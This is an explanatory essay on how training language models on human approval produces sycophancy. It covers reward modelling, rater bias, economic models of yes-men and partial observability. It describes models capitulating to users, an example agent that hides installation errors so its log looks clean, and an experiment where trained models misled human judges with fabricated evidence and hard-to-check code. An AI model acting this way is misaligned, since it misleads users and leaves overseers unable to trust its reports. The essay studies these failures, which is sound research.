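# Why training AI systems for human approval produces sycophancy

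## How approval enters training, and what an explanation must account for

Sycophancy in a language model means agreeing with, yielding to or praising a user more than the evidence or the merits support. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. A user asked OpenAI's GPT-4 which country produced the most rice in 2020, and it correctly answered China. The user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" GPT-4 apologized, changed its answer to India, cited United Nations food data and thanked the user for the correction. When the user asked for a final answer, it repeated India. The user had given no reason for the doubt and had not mentioned any other country.

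The usual explanation is that developers train assistants on human approval, people approve of being agreed with, and so the assistants learn to agree. Several other explanations now compete with it, and they differ on where in training sycophancy starts.

### The training sequence

A developer first trains a network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues text rather than answering questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with the same question about Germany and Italy (an example from Lambert's 2025 *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model to respond to users. The developer continues next-token training on example conversations but counts only the assistant's replies toward the error, so the model learns to reply as the examples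 do. Nobody compares two responses at this stage, but if the example replies give in easily to users, the model learns to do the same.

Approval enters training through preference labels, which raters create by reading two responses to the same prompt and marking the better one. OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern for this. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts for fine-tuning, 33,000 for comparisons and 31,000 for the final optimization. They acknowledged that the result reflected the preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and researchers, rather than any broader notion of human values.

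Raters cannot judge every response a model might produce, so the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. It is usually a copy of the fine-tuned model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. The standard link between that number and the raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

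The left side is the chance that a rater prefers response A to response B for the prompt $x$. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the difference between their rewards, $r_A$ and $r_B$, into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 for A gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. The formula assumes that each response has a positive strength $p$ and that A wins a share $p_A/(p_A+p_B)$ of comparisons. Writing each strength as $e^r$ makes this share depend only on the difference in rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward does not change the probability. Training then adjusts the reward model to minimize the average of $-\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over the labels.

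The reward gap that matters for sycophancy is the average reward of agreeing responses minus that of correcting responses to the same prompt. Suppose a user has made a mistake and 60% of raters prefer the response that goes along with it. A reward model that fits those choices must score the agreeing response $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ higher than the correcting one. The label doesn't include the rater's reason, so a rater who liked the clearer prose and one who shared the user's mistake produce the same data.

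In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer now trains the assistant to score well on the reward model, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, treated as a set of probabilities over possible responses. The prompt is $x$, and $y$ is a response drawn from $\pi$. The reward model gives the score $r(x,y)$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over responses. The starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is usually the fine-tuned one and stays fixed. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and is zero when they are identical. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the divergence is penalized, so a small $\beta$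 lets the model move further from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to increase its reward.

The penalty exists because the reward is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the quality the developer wants. Optimization pressure is how far training pushes the model toward high-scoring responses. Notation varies and can mislead. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) multiplies the penalty by $1/\beta$, so a larger $\beta$ there means more pressure. The objective also has an exact solution, which reweights the starting model toward high-reward responses and matters for one of the accounts below.

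Direct preference optimization (DPO) optimizes the same objective without a separate reward model, by training the assistant directly on the labelled pairs. The implicit reward for a response is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's probability for that response to the starting model's. Training raises this reward for chosen responses relative to rejected ones.

A developer can also apply a reward model without changing the assistant. Best-of-N selection draws N responses to a prompt, scores each with the reward model and returns the one with the highest score. When N is 1, this is the same as using the assistant alone, and a larger N selects more strongly for high scores. This is useful in experiments because the assistant stays fixed, so any change in behavior as N grows must come from how the reward model ranks the responses.

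Few current models follow the sequence this neatly. Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, was fine-tuned on about a million examples, then trained on about a million preference pairs, and then put through a short stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks answers to problems such as mathematics. The preferences need not come from a person either. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that 125,000 of the preference pairs for the institute's OLMo 3 were made by simply labelling a large model's response as better than a much smaller model's, and that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged another 125,000. Lambert notes that frontier laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, but in open models much of the preference data reflects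 human approval only indirectly, if at all.

### Five forms, and the agreement that is not sycophancy

The model responds to the user's stance, which is the belief or opinion that a message states or implies. For example, asking why experts lie about climate change implies a belief that they do. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia classify errors that a model would make without a stance in the prompt as failures of competence, not sycophancy. Most tests of sycophancy therefore ask the same question with and without the stance and compare the answers.

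The simplest form of sycophancy is deferring to a user's false claim. When Sharma and colleagues added a user's hesitant wrong guess to factual questions, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with Meta's LLaMA 2 affected most and GPT-4 least. But a user's claim can also be good evidence, as when a pharmacist reports a dosage, and the model should then update its answer. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) judge an update by the support available when the model answers, because the model has no answer key. By this standard, deferring to a user's lucky guess is unjustified, while updating on a well-supported claim is not sycophantic even if the claim turns out to be wrong. Most benchmarks are cruder. They count "regressive" changes, from a right answer to a wrong one, and so miss cases where the model defers without justification but happens to end up with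 the right answer.

Capitulation, the rice case, means giving up an answer already stated because the user objects. A change of mind is warranted when it comes from a new argument or fact, or from a real recheck. The two are hard to tell apart in a single exchange, but rates across many exchanges help. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), pushback turned about 42% of correct trivia answers into wrong ones but corrected only about 13% of wrong answers. Part of that difference arises because a model that changes its answer has many wrong answers to choose from and only one right one. Still, a user who objected to everything would make these models less accurate on any set of questions they had mostly answered correctly. The wording of the objection also matters. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), a bare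 "Are you sure?" changed 4 to 11% of answers, and an explicit false counter-claim changed 15 to 34%.

On questions with no agreed right answer, sycophancy takes the form of mirroring the user's views. In the standard test, the user gives a short biography that includes political, philosophical or professional views, then asks the model to choose between two positions. The model is mirroring if its choice changes with the biography. Agreement with a single user doesn't show this, because the model may legitimately hold the same view. A model that ignored the biographies would agree with about half of a balanced set of users.

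Inflated praise is harder to identify than factual error, because the quality of a poem can't be checked against a correct answer. Sharma and colleagues instead tested whether feedback on the same text changed with what the user said about it. They asked for feedback on mathematical solutions, arguments and poems, and varied only whether the user claimed to like the text, dislike it or have written it. The feedback became more positive or negative to match the user's claim. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) classifies inflated praise by whether it targets the person, the process or the outcome. Deserved praise and ordinary courtesy are fine.

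The last form of sycophancy is accepting a false premise. Sharma's team asked assistants to analyze famous poems that the user had credited to the wrong poet. They used only poems for which the assistants could name the correct poet when asked directly. The assistants often repeated the user's error, in one case discussing John Donne's "Song" as the work of Sylvia Plath. Accepting a false premise is appropriate when the user presents it as fiction or a hypothesis. If a model lacks the information to recognize that a premise is false, its error is due to ignorance rather than sycophancy.

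Unlike deference, praise and premise acceptance can leave the model's own judgment unchanged, and any explanation must account for this difference. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) distinguishes "substantive" sycophancy, where the judgment shifts toward the user, from "social" sycophancy, where it need not. Sycophancy can also occur through omission, and *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists leaving out an uncomfortable caveat as a form of endorsement.

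### Why one cause does not obviously fit

The forms of sycophancy differ a great deal in strength. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three tests on OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, three small open models whose developers published a copy from each stage of training. The finished models sided with the user's opinion 92 to 94% of the time, gave up correct answers under rebuttal 43 to 68% of the time, and scored 74 to 87% on a measure of validating, indirect or premise-accepting advice. These percentages are not on the same scale (chance alone would give about 50% on the opinion test), so they rank the forms only loosely. Sharma and colleagues provide better evidence that the forms are separate. When they optimized responses harder against the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased, whereas a single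 tendency to agree would have made them all move together.

The timing of sycophancy also complicates an explanation based on approval. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found that every base model they tested deferred to a claim, before any training on human ratings. Giving in to a bare objection mostly appeared later, and in some models it was already strong after supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

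Nearly the same training can also produce different results. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 both went through SFT, then DPO, then training with verifiable rewards. Blank and colleagues measured how often each model dropped a correct answer when challenged. With DPO, the rate rose from 12% to 32% for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 but fell slightly for Tülu 3. The size of OLMo 3's increase also depends on the test. Under the escalating rebuttals that Yang and colleagues used, some with arguments and citations, OLMo 3 already gave way 60% of the time after SFT, and DPO added only about three points.

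Large commercial models vary as much. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad suggested answers that contradicted the model's own, half of them correct. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggestion 78% of the time, compared with 21% for Claude Opus 5. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, Sonnet adopted it 98% of the time and Opus only 27%. A low rate of yielding may therefore reflect either good judgment or stubbornness.

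The competing accounts emphasize different causes. In the first, raters may share a user's mistaken belief and mark the agreeing response as better because they think it is true. Partial observability is a wider problem, in which evaluators see only part of what makes a response good and so approve of responses that only look right. On the amplification account, a reward that slightly favors agreement is enough to produce sycophancy, because optimization enlarges that bias. Another account treats approval as a proxy that tracks quality well for ordinary responses but poorly for the unusual ones that strong optimization finds. According to the persona account, the model has learned to play an agreeable character, and agreeing with users is part of the role. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad propose that factual sycophancy is a failure of in-context updating, in which the model revises its answers based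 on the prompt, as it should, but gives a user's unsupported assertion too much weight.

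## Raters who judge answers by what they already believe

Suppose a user asks an assistant why the Great Wall of China can be seen from the Moon. One response gives reasons, and another points out that nobody can see the Wall from there. The contractor comparing the two has a few minutes to decide, and she has believed since school that the Wall is visible from the Moon. Unless she looks it up, she will probably rate the false response higher because she thinks it is accurate.

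A rater who can't check an answer has little to go on except her own belief, and a diligent rater will use it, even if she isn't vain and has no wish to please the user. Telling her to put accuracy first may make things worse, because she will then give that belief more weight.

Raters' beliefs shape labels in other areas. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) review this research in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. Sap and colleagues found that annotators' beliefs and identities influenced which language they marked as toxic, and Santy and colleagues found that language datasets and models align disproportionately with Western, white, college-educated and younger people. Whether language is toxic is more open to opinion than whether a wall is visible, so applying these findings to plain facts is a modest inference.

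### Yes-men and newspapers

*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) models this problem in firms that judge their workers subjectively. A manager wants to estimate some quantity, such as the value of a project. A worker can research it, and the harder he works, the more accurate his estimate becomes, but the manager can't measure his effort directly. She has only her own rough estimate to compare with his, so she rewards him when his report comes close to it, as described in *Information Sharing and Incentives in Organizations* (de Bettignies and Zabojnik, 2013).

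This works well enough while the worker has no idea what she thinks. They are both trying to estimate the same true value, so his best guess at her estimate is his best guess at the truth, and research improves it. Problems start when he picks up hints about her opinion.

Suppose he estimates from his research that the project is worth \$10 million, with a typical error (a standard deviation) of \$1 million. The manager's estimate has a typical error of \$2 million. He has heard a rumour that the manager's estimate is \$16 million, and the rumour has a typical error of \$1 million. If the errors are independent and he knows nothing else, he should weight each figure by one over its squared error. When he estimates the project's value, his research gets a weight of 1 and the rumour gets 1/(4+1) = 0.2, because the rumour contains both the manager's error and its own. His best estimate is therefore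 \$11 million. When he estimates the manager's opinion, the weights swap and his best guess is \$15 million. He is paid for being close to the manager, so he reports \$15 million.

In Prendergast's model, the firm creates this incentive to conform because it needs the worker to exert effort. The firm may do better to drop incentive pay and keep the worker honest. Prendergast also found that the incentive to conform is likely to make decision-making more centralized.

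Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, disputed the trade-off by showing that an optimally designed contract gets both effort and truthful reports from the worker. Conformity therefore comes from a particular way of paying people and isn't an inevitable result of subjective judgment. But an ordinary preference label is a crude contract because it records a choice without the reason for it.

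*Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, raises a different objection. The boss Prendergast describes ought to hide her opinion until the last possible moment, yet real bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions clear. The post suggests that they are displaying dominance, or that their own superiors will judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them. Chatbot users reveal what they think simply because they are asking about it. An assistant often reads the user's opinion before it answers, so if that user also rates the answer, the assistant is in the same position as a worker who already knows what the boss thinks.

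Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro's *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006) finds a related effect without a boss or pay scheme. It models news outlets that want readers to think well of them. High-quality outlets know the truth and report it, while ordinary outlets have imperfect information and choose what to report. Readers can't tell the two kinds apart, but they have a prior opinion about the story.

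Suppose readers think it 70% likely that a minister took a bribe, and an ordinary outlet's information is right 80% of the time. Readers then see a 70% chance that a high-quality outlet will report the bribe, but only a 62% chance that an honest ordinary outlet will (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2), because some of its errors will clear a guilty minister. A report of the bribe is therefore slight evidence of quality. A reader who thought the outlet 50% likely to be high quality raises that to 53% after reading that the minister took the bribe, and lowers it to 44% after reading that he did not.

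An ordinary outlet whose information clears the minister can thus gain by reporting the bribe anyway. Readers foresee this and discount such reports, so the slant stops growing once reporting the bribe and reporting innocence help the outlet's reputation equally. With these numbers, that happens when the outlet reverses about 21% of its findings of innocence. The readers in this model reason correctly, because a source that agrees with what they have good reason to believe is more likely to be a good source. The bias arises because outlets respond to that inference.

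The slant is restrained by the chance that readers will find out the truth. If the truth is certain to emerge, an outlet in this example that clears the minister when its information does so will be right 63% of the time. A wrong report would expose it as ordinary, so it does better to report honestly. De Bettignies and Zabojnik build a similar check into their model of a firm, where the worker's reward depends on whether the manager's final estimate proves close to the true value, as when a drug must pass clinical trials. Preference labelling usually has no such check. The contractor marks her choice and goes on to the next pair without being told whether the answer about the Wall was true.

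### From hiring to training

*Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (Cotra, 2021) applies a version of this argument to machine learning. Cotra compares the problem to that of an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. Some applicants are "Saints" who want to help, some are "Sycophants" who will do whatever makes the child happy in the short term, and some are "Schemers" with plans of their own. The child could pick the candidate whose strategy sounds best, but can't tell which strategies are good. Or the child could show the candidates how an eight-year-old would decide and hire whoever decides most similarly. This second test is belief matching, and it selects someone who will run the company as an eight-year-old would.

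Although hiring stands for training in the analogy, a model doesn't have to choose to conform, as Prendergast's worker does out of self-interest. It doesn't need to form a view of its evaluators either, because training strengthens whatever behavior won their approval.

Cotra was mostly worried about models that pursue approval itself, which she calls Sycophants. One of her examples is a financial adviser that puts customers into Ponzi schemes because the returns look excellent. A model doesn't need that goal to tell a user that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. It could do so out of something closer to habit, having learned that this kind of answer scores well.

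She also reports an optimistic reply that rewarding honest answers where people can check them might produce a model that also answers honestly where people are mistaken. Raters know the answers to many questions, and if models generalize from those, a few scattered wrong labels on popular misconceptions might do little harm. How much this helps depends on how the wrong labels are distributed.

### What the labels add up to

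Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and a pair of responses, one agreeing and one correcting. Let $q$ be the share of raters who hold the same false belief, and let $a$ be the chance that a rater picks the response that matches her own view. The agreeing response then wins with probability

$$P = qa + (1-q)(1-a)$$

In practice, $a$ is below 1, because raters also care about clarity and tone, and because a good correction sometimes changes a rater's mind. Suppose $a$ is 0.8. Raters who share the user's belief then pick the agreeing response 80% of the time, and the others pick it 20% of the time. If 60% of raters share the belief, the agreeing response wins 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% of comparisons.

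Under the Bradley-Terry formula, those odds mean that the agreeing response's reward is higher by ln(0.56/0.44) ≈ 0.24. In their analysis of how RLHF amplifies sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues measure rater bias by averaging these log-odds over pairs of agreeing and correcting responses. They prove that when raters' choices fit the formula, this measure has the same sign as the reward gap.

Rearranging the equation shows where that sign changes:

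$$P - \tfrac{1}{2} = (2a-1)\left(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

As long as raters favor their own beliefs at all ($a$ above one half), the answer that agrees with the user wins most comparisons when more than half of the raters share the user's error. The tilt is zero at 50% and negative below that. If 40% share the error, the tilt is −0.24, and training on the labels pushes the model to correct the user. If 90% share it, the agreeing answer wins 74% of comparisons and the tilt is about 1.05.

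Hiring more raters from the same population doesn't help. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that independent errors centred on the right answer tend to average out, but a shift in one direction can survive any amount of averaging. They are concerned with raters working under stress, and offer this as a hypothesis to test, but the same statistics apply to a shared misconception. Majority voting, which a developer might use to clean up noisy labels, even makes the bias larger, because it removes disagreement that had limited the popular error. If five independent raters vote on each pair in the 60% example, agreement wins 61% of the time instead of 56%, and the tilt rises from 0.24 to about 0.45.

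### A popular error is not the same as the user's error

So far, this account explains why a model might tell people that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. It doesn't yet explain sycophancy, which would mean telling this only to people who already believe it.

A second user says, correctly, that the Wall can't be seen from the Moon. The same raters compare a response that agrees with her to one that contradicts her. Only 40% share her view, so they prefer the agreeing response 44% of the time, and the tilt is −0.24. The labels favor the popular error for both users, and the average tilt toward agreement across the two is exactly zero. A model that learned these preferences perfectly would say the Wall is visible from the Moon, even to users who correctly said it wasn't.

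Real models do shift their answers toward what the user believes. *Pander Score* (2026) measures how much a model's endorsement of a claim changes with the user's apparent belief in it, so a model that ignored the user's belief would score about zero. For users who were mostly seeking an answer, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored +28, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.7 Flash +16 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol +7. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored +1, statistically indistinguishable from zero. When users mostly assigned a task instead, GLM-5.2 rose to +70 and even Claude Fable 5 rose to +19. Independent raters who simply voted their own beliefs would not reward a model for shifting with the user in either setting.

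Labels can reward agreement with whichever user is present, for example when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses. Someone who sincerely makes a false claim believes it, so 100% of the raters for that claim hold the belief, agreement wins 80% of comparisons, and the tilt is ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39. Someone who makes the opposite claim also prefers agreement 80% of the time. Each rater is judging by their own opinion about the Wall, but the only pattern that holds across both sets of labels is that the response agreeing with the prompt usually wins.

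The other way is for independent raters to reward supportiveness, meaning that they favor the response that is kinder to the user or saves the user's face, even when they don't hold the user's view. Suppose this adds ten points to the agreeing response's chances with every rater, so that those who share the user's belief choose it 90% of the time and the rest 30%. Agreement now wins with both users:

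| Who labels the responses | User states the popular error (60% of raters share it) | User states the truth (40% of raters share it) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent raters who follow their own beliefs | 56% (tilt +0.24) | 44% (tilt −0.24) |
| Independent raters who also favor supportiveness | 66% (tilt +0.66) | 54% (tilt +0.16) |
| The user who wrote the prompt | 80% (tilt +1.39) | 80% (tilt +1.39) |

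With this much supportiveness, raters favour agreement overall once a third of them hold the error, rather than half. But on a misconception that only 5% of people hold, they would still prefer the correction two times in three. Author labelling has no such limit, because the only rater is the author, who always holds the belief. The two routes therefore differ most on rare errors. On that 5% misconception, the tilt is +1.39 with author labels and about −0.71 with independent raters this supportive.

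Raters' beliefs may also produce sycophancy less directly, through what the reward model learns from their labels. Prompt writers and raters often come from similar populations, so a belief that is common among raters will be common among users too. Suppose 90% of both groups hold some belief, true or false. If raters vote independently and follow only their own opinions, they will prefer the response that agrees with the user in about 82% of comparisons on the subject. A reward model could fit those labels fairly well by learning to favor agreement with the user, without ever learning which beliefs are popular.

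Cotra gives an example of this sort of substitution, in which a network trained to recognize a type of object from red examples learns to recognize redness instead of shape. Whether reward models make a similar substitution is an empirical question. Shapira and colleagues' proofs rule it out by assuming that the reward model has unlimited data and can fit each prompt separately. A real reward model has limited data and has to generalize, so popular errors could still teach it to favor agreement with users, though probably less strongly than author labels would.

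### The author-coupling conjecture

Shapira and colleagues call the tendency to favor one's own belief self-agreement, and distinguish it from supportiveness toward the user. If self-agreement contributes significantly to the bias, they argue, the bias should be strongest when the same person writes the prompt and labels the responses, because a separate labeler's beliefs are not tied to the belief in the prompt. They therefore conjecture that "author-coupled" RLHF produces more sycophantic reward models and assistants than RLHF with independent labelers, but they offer no experiment to test this.

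The conjecture matters in practice because developers can choose whether the people who write prompts also rate the answers. They are the same people when a company trains on its own users' thumbs-up ratings, and mostly different people when it sends those users' prompts to contractors. Contractors who both write the prompts and rate the answers are harder to classify. Someone who sincerely asks about the Wall will judge the answer by her own misconception, but someone who makes up a false claim to test the model knows it is false and will probably reward the correction.

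One test would have authors and strangers label the same pairs of responses, then compare how strongly each group favors agreement. A stronger preference among authors would support the conjecture as stated, but it wouldn't show that self-agreement was the reason. Authors have also exposed their views to the assistant and may mind being corrected, which strangers have less reason to do. To separate these explanations, the experimenter would also need a group of strangers who share the author's false belief. If this group favored agreement as strongly as the authors did, shared belief would be enough to explain the result, and finding raters who know the subject would remove much of the bias. If the authors' preference was clearly stronger, some of it would come from being personally contradicted, and teaching raters the facts would not remove that part.

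## Evaluators who cannot see the whole truth

A rater with no mistaken beliefs can still reward the wrong response if she can't see everything that matters about it. Suppose an AI agent is installing software, and she judges it by a log of its work. In one log, the installation fails with an error message. In another, the same installation fails but the agent suppresses the message, so the log looks clean. She reasonably prefers the clean log given what she can see, and rewarding it teaches the agent to suppress errors.

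*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) builds a theory of partial observability around this example. The theory applies to sycophancy because a rater often cannot see whether an answer is true, just as she cannot see a suppressed error.

### Training for appearances

In the theory, an agent's behavior produces a sequence of states $s$, meaning everything that actually happened, and this sequence has a true value $G(s)$. The rater sees only an observation $O(s)$, such as the log, and several different sequences may produce the same one. She forms a belief $B(s' \mid O(s))$, which gives a probability to each sequence $s'$ that could lie behind what she sees, and judges the log by its average value under that belief:

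$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s')$$

Her choices between logs follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with these apparent values as the rewards. Ordinary RLHF doesn't account for what she couldn't see, so with enough comparisons the reward model learns $G_{\text{obs}}$, up to an added constant. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average true value of what a model $\pi$ does, and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ its average apparent value. The developer wants a high $J$, but training maximizes $J_{\text{obs}}$. DPO has the same problem because it fits the same choices.

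In the software example, the agent has installed graphics drivers, worth 1 point, and can now try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on its chips. The attempt succeeds half the time. Success adds 10 points, and failure subtracts 5, or 6 if the agent hides it. When the log contains nothing about CUDA, the rater thinks the agent is as likely to have never tried as to have failed and hidden the error.

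A silent log therefore looks to her like an even chance of 1 or −5, which averages −2. An admitted failure is worth −4, so she prefers silence to admission, even though a hidden failure is worse than an admitted one.

| What the agent does after installing the drivers | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3.0 | 4.5 |
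| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 |

Training selects the agent that hides errors. If the rater thought a log that reported no errors was more than five-sixths likely to conceal a failure, the rater would score it lower than a log that admitted one, and training would select the agent that logs honestly.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define two ways in which training for appearances goes wrong. Both start from the rater's error about a particular sequence:

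$$E^+(s) = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)), \qquad E^-(s) = \max(0,\; G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s))$$

$E^+$ is how much she overestimates it and $E^-$ is how much she underestimates it. A bar over either symbol means the average over everything a model does.

A model $\pi$ shows *deceptive inflation* relative to a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ if $\bar{E}^+(\pi) > \bar{E}^+(\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) > J_{\text{obs}}(\pi_{\text{ref}})$, meaning that the rater overestimates it more and it looks better to the rater. The agent that hides errors shows deceptive inflation relative to the one that logs them, because the rater overestimates it by an average of 1.5 points instead of zero. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive, so it leaves open whether the model aims at approval.

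A model $\pi$ shows *overjustification* if, compared with a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the rater underestimates its work less ($\bar{E}^-(\pi) < \bar{E}^-(\pi_{\text{ref}})$) but the work is worse ($J(\pi) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}})$). Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that they did last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

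The software agent can do this too. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, and the rater is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure. The agent should stop after the drivers, which has a true value of 1, but the rater would see a silent log and estimate the value at −4.4. Trying the installation and logging the likely failure has a true value of −2.5, and the rater would estimate it at −2.5. Training therefore selects a visible but pointless attempt over an honest decision to stop.

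Their main theorem covers cases where the same events always produce the same observation. Take a model that is best by appearance but not in truth, and compare it with one that is best in truth but not by appearance. The best-looking model must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof rests on an identity that holds for any model:

$$\bar{E}^+(\pi) - \bar{E}^-(\pi) = J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi)$$

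Moving from the truly best model to the best-looking one raises $J_{\text{obs}}$ and lowers $J$, so $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ increases. This difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, so overestimation must rise or underestimation must fall. Rising overestimation with a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ is deceptive inflation, and falling underestimation with a lower $J$ is overjustification.

The theorem doesn't quantify either effect. It also depends on the rater not knowing exactly how the model behaves. Lang and colleagues prove that if she did know, and reasoned perfectly, $J_{\text{obs}}$ would equal $J$ and the problem would disappear. For example, a rater who knew that the agent always hides its failures would conclude from a silent log that it had failed. Lang and colleagues call these conditions unrealistic, and they are especially so during training, when the model's behavior keeps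 changing.

### When hidden truth produces agreement

In conversation, the hidden state is whether the answer is true. The rater sees how fluent and confident the answer is, and how well it fits what she expects. If a true answer is worth 1 and a false one 0, an answer's apparent value is the probability she assigns to its being true.

Suppose a beekeeper states a belief about treating hives and asks the assistant about it. The rater knows nothing about bees, but reasonably assumes that beekeepers are right about hives 80% of the time. She sees two equally polished responses, one agreeing with the beekeeper and one correcting the belief, and gives the agreeing one an 80% chance of being true. She can't tell which beekeepers are mistaken, so she rewards agreement with all of them.

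Now compare two assistants that both know the truth about hives. One always tells it, and the other always agrees with the beekeeper.

| Assistant | Answers that are true | Rater's average estimate | Average overestimation | Average underestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth | 100% | 68% | 0 | 0.32 |
| Always agrees | 80% | 80% | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Training favors the assistant that always agrees, which shows both deceptive inflation and overjustification relative to the truthful one. The rater's estimate of the agreeable assistant is exactly right on average, but her labels still push the model toward agreeing with mistaken beekeepers.

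A rater who trusts the user can reward sycophancy without sharing the user's error or caring about the user's feelings. If she expects users to be right only 30% of the time on a subject, she will instead reward the AI for contradicting them, even when they are correct. AI systems trained this way should therefore defer more where users seem knowledgeable and raters can't check, and less where users have a reputation for being wrong. Better evidence in the AI's correction can also outweigh her trust. If she puts the odds that the user is right at 4 to 1, that evidence would have to be more than four times as likely to accompany a true correction as a false one.

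When a user asks a question without stating a belief, raters who cannot see the whole truth can reward persuasive error, which isn't sycophancy because the assistant has no user's stance to follow. Suppose that in a rater's experience confident answers are true 90% of the time and hesitant ones 60%. The rater would then value a confident false answer at 0.9, and training would make the assistant sound confident whether or not it was right. It would be just as convincing when contradicting a user as when agreeing with one. The usual test, which compares the answers given to users with opposite beliefs, would show no change, but people would accept more false answers than they did before training.

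### An experiment on persuasive error

The best-known test of this explanation looked at persuasion. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models of that period on reading comprehension and programming, neither of which involved a user with an opinion. The reading model had to choose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argue for its choice. The programming model had to write a program that would pass a full set of tests, 34 per problem on average.

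For the reading task, they tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of such arguments, and the other on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers. For the programming task, they based the reward on whether a program passed the two simplest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

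They then paid 35 people to judge the reading answers, with three minutes per answer, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes per program. Both groups earned bonuses for correct judgments. Training barely changed how often the outputs were correct, but people approved them more often in every setting. The false-positive rate below is the share of wrong outputs that people accepted as right, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

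| Task and reward | Rise in approval | People's error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The judges put in at least as much effort after the models were trained, spending slightly longer on the programs and writing slightly more tests. The trained reading model made up more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued consistently, where the untrained one had sometimes argued for both answers. The trained programming model's code was harder to read and more likely to pass the judges' own tests. In one case, its program was wrong but passed every test the judge wrote, and only 27% of the official ones. The untrained model's program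 passed 58% of the official tests, but a judge would usually catch a program like that on the first try.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and found that the reading setup differed from what the original paper had suggested. The reward models never saw the passage, so they couldn't have recognized a right answer. The model in training saw only about the first 480 tokens, which in 86 to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question, so it could hardly learn to answer correctly.

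They reran the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, and gave the full passage to both the reward model and the model in training. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the passage but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing passage therefore explains most of the failure to improve, but the older model or the lack of reasoning must explain some of the original pattern. They didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming model.

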